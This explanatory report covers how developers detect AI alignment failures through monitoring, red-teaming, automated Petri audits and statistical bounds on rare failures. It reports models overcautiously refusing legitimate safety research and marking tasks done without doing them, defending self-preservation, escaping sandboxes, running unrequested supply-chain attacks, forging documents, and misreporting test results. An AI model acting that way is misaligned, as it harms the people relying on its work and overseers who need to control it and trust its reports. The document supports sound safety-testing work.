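# Catching AI alignment failures before and during release: testing, staged deployment and commercial pressure

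## What has to be caught, and by when

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build large AI models test a new model before they release it. They usually give it to a small group of users first and to everyone later, and they keep monitoring it after release. They do this partly to find out whether the model does things that neither its developer nor its users wanted.

Such behaviour can arise because developers don't program a modern model's conduct line by line. They first train the model to imitate a huge amount of text, then adjust it with feedback and rewards so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Much of this adjustment is called reinforcement learning. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington think tank CSIS points out that feedback and rewards generally improve a model but can also teach it the wrong lesson, such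 as that cheating is a good way to pass a test. Such lessons matter more now that many models work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and operating other software, whereas a chatbot only answers in text.

### Alignment failures, misuse and dangerous capability

An alignment failure occurs when a model's learned tendencies, rather than misuse by a user, lead it to act against what its developer or user intended. In a mild case, a chatbot flatters a user by praising a business plan with an obvious flaw, because agreeable answers earned good ratings in training. A coding model that claims to have run tests when it didn't is another example.

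A model can also exceed its permission. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal research model that was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The model broke out of its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and posted them on the public code site GitHub. The rules of its benchmark did ask for a GitHub post, so the model had conflicting instructions. This still counts as a failure, because its operators had told it where to post the results and had confined it to a sandbox.

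Alignment failures are harder to separate from ordinary errors than the definition suggests. CSIS treats hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by accident, as reliability failures, and reserves a more serious category for models that exploit loopholes or conceal information in pursuit of a goal. A false report of "all tests passed" could belong to either category. The model may have lost track of what it did, or it may have learned that claims of success score well. The user sees the same message either way, so the developer has to investigate further to find the cause.

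Misuse is a different problem from alignment failure. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse as people applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, such as running scams. A model that writes a fraudster's email has done what its user asked. Its developer may well have wanted it to refuse, but the harmful purpose came from the user.

Dangerous capability concerns what a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. A model may be able to break into computer systems but never try unless asked. Capability still determines how much harm an alignment failure can do, since a model that ignores its limits is much more dangerous if it can also hack.

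Developers' written rules focus mostly on models' capabilities. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published account of which test results call for which safeguards or delays. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR's list of covered threats explicitly includes misalignment or loss of control only for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also has loss of control among its risk tiers. Still, by METR's count, a model could mislead its users every day without falling under any threat that most of the twelve policies named.

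### The points between training and general use

Developers look for alignment failures with two basic tools. An evaluation is a fixed, repeatable test that yields a score or a rate. Red-teaming is open-ended probing, in which people or other models try to make the model misbehave. Developers can use both at any point from training onwards, but who does the testing changes over time, and so does how much the developer can undo.

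During training, the developer's own researchers test checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and automated monitors watch what the model does in its practice tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one such system. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries then go to human teams. OpenAI estimated that the system adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Outsiders can also examine a model during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations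 access to material that included checkpoints and training data.

Nearly everything is reversible during training, at least in principle. The developer can stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint, repair the faulty reward and train again. That holds only while the model can't reach outside systems, and developers can't assume it won't. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, concedes that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally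 this would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

The next check comes before internal deployment, when the company's own staff start to use the model in their work. It's easy to neglect because no customer is involved and the testers and first users share an employer, but the model's access can expand sharply at this point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* pairs this stage with alignment tests and close monitoring, whereas the research stage relies on containment. The reason, according to ITHome's Chinese account of the same post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, is that employees may let the model use the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. A developer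 can withdraw access from its own staff in an afternoon without breaking a contract, but it can't recall data that has already left the company.

Much of the formal testing happens before a limited release, when the developer has something close to the finished product. OpenAI's entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes red-teaming the models that come out of post-training, the phase that fits them to human preferences, and then adding safeguards such as monitoring to the product. Outside testers often take part. The people who weigh the results usually did not run the tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The developer can still retrain the model, restrict it or hold it back,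 as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, but it loses time and money by doing so.

Limited release begins staged deployment, in which a developer gives access to growing groups of users and checks the model before each expansion. The check before general release is the first that can draw on the experience of customers using the model for their own purposes. The developer also publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks, so that outsiders can judge some of the evidence. Withdrawing the model at this stage disappoints a few customers, who may not yet have built much on it.

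Once the model is in general use, the developer's monitors keep running, and users, journalists and independent researchers report the problems they find, whether or not they were looking for them. The main remedy left is rollback, which means withdrawing the model or restoring an earlier version. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI already has systems for taking down the models it serves to the public. A rollback prevents further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. It also works only if the model runs on computers the developer controls. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people have copies that no one can recall.

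### What "in time" means

A developer catches a failure in time if it detects the failure, and its response takes effect, before the harm becomes serious or irreversible. Counting from the moment the misbehaviour starts, the condition is

detection delay + response delay < time until the harm is serious or irreversible.

Some figures exist for how long detection and response take. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. In November OpenAI introduced a central switch for its research systems, which Raj reports cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. That excludes the time someone needs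 to work out whether the alarm is real, which is likely to be the longest part. The targets that Help Net Security describes allow 30 minutes to issue an alert once a concern has surfaced, and another 30 for the responders to rule out a false alarm or else pause the activity. A response could therefore take about an hour and still meet every target.

Whether detection within an hour is fast enough depends on how soon the harm would occur. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, so detection within an hour would have left ample time to respond. But OpenAI was testing its own monitors on an incident it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how fast they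 would notice something unfamiliar. The model that posted to GitHub took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox. A monitor that detected the search early might have left time to stop it, but one that detected only the post would have been too late.

OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival company's model. Nobody was harmed, but the post had disclosed a private research result, and deleting it could not make the result private again. Whether an action can be reversed depends on the action and its surroundings, and a developer can judge this before it knows whether the model will misbehave.

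The harm from each hour of delay in catching a failure depends on exposure, the number of people, systems or tasks the model touches while the failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a model misreports its work once in every 10,000 tasks. A trial of 2,000 tasks will most likely turn up nothing. At a million tasks a day, the model produces about 100 false reports daily, or about 300 if the developer takes three days to notice. Starting with a small group of users limits the number of false reports but also makes a rare failure harder to detect, so a limited release with no observed failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

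These quantities explain why the same tendency can be a nuisance in a chatbot and a disaster in an agent. Suppose a chatbot falsely reports that it has checked some code. The user runs the code, finds the fault and complains, and the developer can correct the model the following week with little lost. If the same model is working overnight with access to a company's live database, it might report a backup it never made and then delete the old tables. Detection within 15 minutes would be excellent for the chatbot but may be too late to save the data. Failures can also take longer to detect in agents because, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, each step can look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

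Text can cause harm too. A person who stops taking a medicine because a chatbot agreed they should may suffer an injury that no update can repair. People also tend to like flattery, unlike a break-in, so they may be slow to complain about it or never do so.

Legal deadlines do little about slow detection. The European code for general-purpose AI gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but both periods start only when the provider becomes aware. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the code doesn't cover misalignment without a security incident or measurable harm. Companies can report such cases voluntarily, and OpenAI published six with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026.

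### Learning from small failures, or stopping too soon

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models gradually makes them safer. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) claims that deployment had taught the company far more than research alone could have, partly because misuse often differed from what it had feared most. OpenAI later explained that if AI arrived in one sudden leap, it would make sense to treat today's systems with outsized caution, as the company did when it at first withheld its early model GPT-2. But if progress comes in steps, each system is practice for the next, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this argument reasonably well. Limited internal use of the long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

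The argument holds only if small failures come before large ones and resemble them, and if the developer notices them and waits until it has dealt with them. Critics doubt that developers will wait. A company earns money from a model once customers can use it, while each further week of testing costs money and may let a rival take the market. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. It also notes that the company reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise. ITPro reports that a lawsuit California's attorney general filed in November 2026 accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegation.

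Even if the case for gradual release is sound, companies may rush it, though not all of their incentives favour haste. OpenAI included the commercial usefulness of basic safety research among its lessons of 2022, and an unreliable agent is hard to sell. In August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security reports OpenAI as saying that the stricter security standards it was introducing had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

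## Looking for misbehaviour: red-teaming, automated audits and targeted tests

Testers can find out what a model is able to do by asking it to do its best. To find out whether it tends to misbehave, they have to give it an opportunity and watch what it does, because a model that lies on request has only followed an instruction. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, calls the second task "a significantly harder scientific problem" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. Developers approach it through an alignment assessment, which is all the evidence they gather on whether a model tends to misbehave.

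### From a list of behaviours to a retrained model

The assessment starts with a list of behaviours to look for. Some come from past incidents, and others from asking what would do the most damage, such as a model quietly weakening the safety research it is helping with. The training data may also hold clues. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI read a set of training examples and estimate the chance that training on them would make a given failure more common. They tried this across 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Leading models did little better than guessing when simply asked for an estimate. A method that also used each failure's usual frequency and the model's earlier tendencies got 69.7% right on a balanced set of cases, where guessing gets 50%. That might help testers decide where to look first, but it is far too inaccurate to replace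 testing.

Next, testers write scenarios. A useful scenario gives the model a task, a tempting wrong way to finish it and clear limits on what it may do. If the limits are vague, graders can't tell whether the model broke them. For example, a tester might ask a coding model to repair a program that keeps failing its tests, and leave the model able to edit the tests. People or auditing models then run the target model through the scenario, and graders read the transcripts.

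When a transcript appears to show misbehaviour, testers run the scenario again, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a single bad transcript may be a fluke. The test itself may also be at fault, for instance if a simulated tool returned nonsense. If the behaviour recurs, testers change one thing at a time to find out what causes it.

Finding the cause of misbehaviour matters because different causes need different fixes. In July 2026, during a test at AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against a real open-source software project. The project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that investigators later asked several models, as a separate question, whether the maintainer was real. All the models gave invalid reasons for their answers, but Mythos 5 did so more often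 than less capable Anthropic models. If poor reasoning ability had been the cause, the less capable models should have done worse. The investigators concluded that Mythos 5 leaned towards whichever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. A developer who accepts that diagnosis would look for the training rewards that taught the model to do this, and wouldn't expect a more capable model to be free of the problem.

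The developer then changes the training data or the rewards, retrains the model and tests it again. The second round needs scenarios that weren't used in the repair as well as the one the model failed. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated safety training can overfit to the tests that found the problem, so that the model passes those tests but improves little otherwise. The training may even teach the model to hide the behaviour. The second round also needs the older tests, in case the repair has broken something that used to work.

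### Open-ended probing and fixed tests

A red-teamer can follow up on anything suspicious. If the model is evasive about a file, for example, they can ask more about it. A fixed evaluation moves on to the next question whatever the model answers, and it can't find failures its writers never thought of.

Red-teaming results are hard to compare because they depend on who did the testing and for how long. If a team finds four problems in last year's model and two in this year's, the new model may be better, or the team may have had less time. An evaluation runs both models through the same scenarios, so developers can compare their scores. It can also catch an old fault that returns after retraining, which a red-teamer looking for new problems could easily miss. Developers can combine the strengths of both methods by turning the problems they find in open-ended probing or ordinary use into repeatable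 tests, as OpenAI did with the model that posted to GitHub.

### How a Petri audit works

Red-teaming by hand is slow, so Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) uses AI models to do most of the work. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and says it has used the tool in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with AISI's red team.

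An audit begins with a seed instruction, a paragraph in ordinary language about what to investigate. Petri comes with more than 170 of them, including one about flattering a user in a manic episode. An auditor model reads the seed, invents the user and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It then talks to the target, the model being tested. If the target uses tools, the auditor also makes up their outputs. For example, when the target tries to open a file, the auditor writes plausible contents for it. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

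A judge model scores the finished transcripts, and people read the worst ones. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the judge has 38 default scoring dimensions. The Decoder reports that the judge scores deception, flattery and power-seeking, among other traits.

In the pilot for Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the company tested 14 models with 111 seed scenarios and drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios three months later. The pilot shows that an auditor can provoke such behaviour, but not how often customers would encounter it, because most customers aren't trying to provoke it.

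Rewinding a conversation complicates counting failures, even within a single audit. If the target refuses in three branches and misbehaves in the fourth, counting misbehaviour in any branch, or only in the last, gives one failure, while averaging over the branches gives a quarter of one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) kept all three counts for this reason in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

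The judge sometimes raises false alarms and sometimes misses things it should flag. When Souly and Kirk's team used an adapted Petri to look for sabotage, the judge flagged a small share of conversations. People reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms. Usually the target had done something less than ideal but given a sensible reason for it. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that their tools sometimes overlooked the model's remarks that its surroundings were simulated, because its written reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The team responded by assessing each message on its own as well as the whole transcript. A judge that has been checked on earlier models may therefore still misjudge a new one.

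According to *When No Benchmark Exists*, Petri's developers found that absolute scores shift with the mix of seeds, while comparisons between models remain informative. The paper also found that Petri's general "concerning" score varied mainly with the target and only a little with the choice of auditor or judge. Some of the other dimensions measured things unrelated to safety or never registered anything. A developer can reasonably use Petri to say that a new model looks worse than the old one on the same seeds, but has much less basis for claiming that the new model is safe because it scored 2 out of 10.

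The auditor can also introduce errors, either by missing problems because it is weak or by creating them because it is heavy-handed. In the sabotage study, the auditor was told to find misalignment and sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them troubling. It changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice. Some targets refused the altered task, and a reader who saw only the refusal rate would have wrongly attributed the problem to the targets.

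### Four models in a simulated laboratory

The sabotage study examined the risk that a model used for safety research at an AI company might deliberately do the work badly, so that later models keep tendencies their developer wanted to remove. Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, each in the role of a coding assistant used inside Anthropic.

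The researchers built every scenario from four settings. The motive for the research was either sensitive, such as reducing a model's self-preservation, or ordinary, such as improving its mathematics. The activity might be writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. The research would change either the assistant itself or another model, and the assistant worked either alone or with a user. The researchers could change one setting at a time to see which ones affected the assistant's behaviour.

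The tests found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar refusals. Refusals depended mostly on the motive of the research. Whether the work would change the assistant itself had no effect on the overall refusal rate, which counts against the idea that the models were protecting themselves. Some of their stated reasons were respectable, such as that a model should not help train itself without human approval. More worryingly for a developer, the models sometimes defended self-preservation as valid and worth keeping.

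When the assistants worked alone, the two refusing models often marked the task as complete without attempting it. They then received an automatic message to continue, and after two or three such messages they sometimes did the work.

The behaviour also occurred outside the experiment. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help AISI staff format text because it described the study's scenarios. In another case, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models under evaluation would report being in deployment. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help after the researcher wrote a page explaining why the work mattered, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

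An open refusal is still an alignment failure if the developer wanted the work done, but it's about the easiest kind to catch because the user sees it at once. Sabotage is more dangerous, and the study's evidence that the models don't engage in it is modest. The team tested a limited set of scenarios, the models could often recognise these as tests, and a model might sabotage work only when it was confident of escaping notice. The result for GPT-5 is weaker still, because the researchers couldn't read its full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

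### The test of GPT-6 Astra

A later AISI test found much more. In the summer of 2026, several models attacked outside systems when their operators had asked them only to complete a security exercise. AISI turned those incidents into a test for GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

Souly and colleagues generated 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each, the model faced a difficult security challenge with a stated target, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. The team switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate filters for blocking such activity, to observe the model's own tendencies.

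GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 carried out no such attacks, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. Some runs hit their time limit while the model was still working towards an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

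The original instructions listed the networks that were in scope. In one variation, Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had led to the most attacks and added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clearer instructions evidently prevent most of the attacks, at least when someone thinks to write them, but ambiguity can't explain the remaining four.

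In those ten scenarios, the model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to continue using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. A developer could easily have counted the requests as good behaviour. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, and they attacked less.

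The main reason to doubt the result is that GPT-6 Astra often remarked on signs that it was in a simulation, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody would suffer. Souly and colleagues accept this but point out that the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from its own tests, describing Astra in its system card as better aligned than Sol. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation that used over 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In a separate overview, OpenAI adds that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

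Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's 54,000 tasks reflect the work its staff give a coding agent, and most of that work presumably offers little reason to attack anyone. AISI put the model under pressure in situations that resembled known disasters. A model can improve on the average task while getting worse in rare, dangerous situations, and an assessment of average performance alone would have missed the attacks. AISI's approach also has a gap, because it started from known failures. Help Net Security reports that the institute calls spotting novel failures an urgent and open question.

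### The checkpoint that Apollo advised against

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early checkpoint to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for strategic deception. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found more scheming and deception in this checkpoint than in any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the checkpoint forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying it, either inside the company or outside, and the warning came early enough for Anthropic to act on it.

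Anthropic had seen similar problems and traced them largely to the checkpoint's willingness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt. Many of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal at all costs, so this willingness would have made its results look especially bad. The checkpoint behaved this way partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out training examples it had prepared to prevent it. Anthropic trained the model further, judged that the problem was largely gone and released a later version instead of the checkpoint Apollo had tested.

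Apollo's warning was effective because it came while Anthropic could still retrain the model. A month after release, Anthropic would have had to either withdraw the product or defend it. However, the evidence that the problem was fixed is less independent than the evidence that it existed. Apollo's published findings concerned the early checkpoint, and Anthropic relied on its own tests to judge the later one fit for release.

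### Outside checks and evidence on repair

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder reports that the collaboration used Petri.

According to the two companies' published accounts, Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse. It also found some flattery in every model from both companies except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make false statements. OpenAI's own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, answered more questions and made more mistakes.

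That last comparison shows why a rival's tests are useful. A company that counted only false answers would prefer Claude, while one that counted only unhelpful refusals would prefer o3, and either could keep improving its own measure without noticing the other. But all the models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't stop a bad release. It could only help the companies repair these models and test the next ones better.

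There is also fairly encouraging evidence that developers can repair the failures they find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems devised the fixes in place of human researchers and mitigated a set of known failures. For each failure, Petri's auditor received a new seed and instructions to invent a fresh scenario instead of reusing a familiar template, which dealt with part of the overfitting problem. The judge then scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10. For jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request to get round the model's refusals, a clear refusal scored 1 and concrete help scored 8 or more. The instructions gave no credit for refusing harmless requests, which would otherwise be the easiest way to get a good score.

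Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, so a blind spot in that model could have affected both the search for remaining faults and the grading. The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important qualifier, because somebody had already found each failure, described it and worked out how to measure it, which is most of the work of an alignment assessment. If fixes of this kind hold up, repairing failures will take little effort and finding them will be the slow part.

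Chen and colleagues warn against judging a repair by only one kind of test. They removed suspicious examples from a real training dataset, and the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour. But conversational audits of the same models using Petri showed little advantage over keeping all the data.

### From the model to the product

So far the thing under test has mostly been a model, but customers use a product. The product wraps the model in a system prompt, tools, memory, filters and a screen, which engineers call the scaffold. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that results for the bare model don't carry over. They write the behaviour of the product as

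B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context, meaning the users, their tasks and whoever supervises them. A test that examines only M can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

In their example, two medical products use the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model and returns the answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. The second is plainly safer, but no test of the model alone could show the difference.

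In support of this, trained coders examined 16 well-known benchmarks for the paper. None measured whether a model helps its user check an answer, and only one partly addressed whether the user can steer how the model works. The researchers also collected 180 transcripts from three models in four scaffolds and scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user verify it. A scaffold designed for that purpose raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the full 2.00, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 in every scaffold. Developers therefore can't test a scaffold on one model and assume it will have the same effect on the next.

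This experiment measured helpfulness in checking answers and did not test for deception or sabotage. The results support the general point that model and scaffold interact, but they don't show how misleading it is to test a model's alignment without its scaffold.

Tests can overstate or understate how much a model will misbehave after release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, which AISI expects would have blocked much of what the model did. The 29.2% figure therefore probably overstates what the public product would do in the same situations. A chatbot test that finds no misbehaviour may understate the risk, because the same model might later be given a company's files, a memory and a whole night to work.

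Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that tests of bare models are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare between companies. They propose that testers keep the scaffold fixed when they compare models, state exactly which set-up they used and limit their claims to it. They also argue that the measures developers usually use to monitor products in use, such as clicks and completed tasks, track what the company wants from the product and may not show whether it serves the user.

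Testers can also make audits more like real use of the product. For the sabotage study, Souly and Kirk's team recorded the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and used them to reproduce its tools and its way of managing long tasks. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audit transcripts' score for passing as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier, less realistic audits.

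It may not hold for other behaviours. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an auditor's results can depend on the material it receives, so a tester who adds realistic documents may also change how hard the auditor pushes. General-purpose seeds are another obstacle. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with Petri's 181 seeds for its experiments with coding agents, kept only the 12 that suited a coding agent best, and then wrote a rephrased version of each.

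For products that can do damage, it makes sense to test twice, once with the safeguards off to learn what the model tends to do and once with everything in place to learn what gets through. The second test goes out of date sooner, because giving an agent a new tool changes the product customers use even if the model stays the same.

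## Estimating how often a failure will occur

An audit can show that a model misbehaves in certain situations. Before release, a developer also needs to know how often customers will encounter misbehaviour, which is hardest to judge when the tests found none.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and testers run n independent conversations with it. Each conversation avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. If the failure is rare, this probability stays high even in a fairly long test. In the earlier example of a model that misreports one task in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 tasks would contain no misreports about 82% of the time.

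After a clean test, the testers can ask how high the failure rate would have to be before their result became implausible. The usual convention is to call a result implausible if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is then the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

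p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n conversations turns up no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the rate were higher, a test of that size would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. On a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures a day, and the clean test is compatible with any number up to that. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the developer would need three million clean trials.

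Medical researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975, because a drug can have side effects that nobody in its trial suffered. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact bound, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of being wrong (0.05 above). The bound also works for very small trials. In their example, a cancer drug is expected to damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients, and doctors want to know whether an added treatment protects them. If seven patients take both and none loses any hearing, the doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the added treatment is below 31%. Seven tests without a failure are therefore informative about a very common failure, but nearly useless for one that happens once in 10,000 times.

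The bound is also an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make side effects that no trial observed look more common than they are. If a developer reports "up to 30,000 failures a day", that figure is the highest number the test did not rule out.

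### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test runs often aren't independent. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra ran each of 100 scenarios five times. If the model had attacked in none of those 500 runs, the rule would have put the attack rate below 0.6%. But if the scenario largely determines whether the model attacks, the four repeats add little information, so the test amounts to about 100 trials and the bound is nearer 3%.

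A tester needs many prompts and also many answers to each, because a single answer can miss a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with published weights on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when 10,000 were sampled for each. These were requests for misuse, but the same reasoning applies to a model that occasionally lies about its work.

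The bound also holds only for the kind of conversation in the test. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. For the worst rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the chance was 19%. Someone who tested only the first wording would probably have missed this failure. Testing with red-team prompts, by contrast, usually gives a failure rate higher than the rate in ordinary use.

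Finally, a test counts only the failures its grader recognises. If the grader catches only a fraction s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(s × n). A grader that misses half of them raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.06%, and the possible failures per day from 30,000 to 60,000. A test that finds no failures can't be used to estimate s. False alarms, on the other hand, inflate the measured failure rate. If a grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, and the model fails in one in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flags will be false and the measured rate will be about eleven times too high. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical reviewers advice that also applies to AI testing: when a study reports no harmful events, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

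### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Counting the failures in a test ignores how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may each produce a good answer, even though one would fail once in a billion tries and the other once in fifty. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this difference to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

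The method starts with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can measure it by sampling many answers to the same prompt. Much of the risk after release tends to come from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method uses only those to estimate how much the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

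Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Q(100) marks the riskiest 1% of prompts, and Q(1,000,000) is roughly what a developer should expect from the worst prompt in a million. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ should fall along a straight line:

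ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

At the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the share is 1/n. Substituting this and solving gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and so Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

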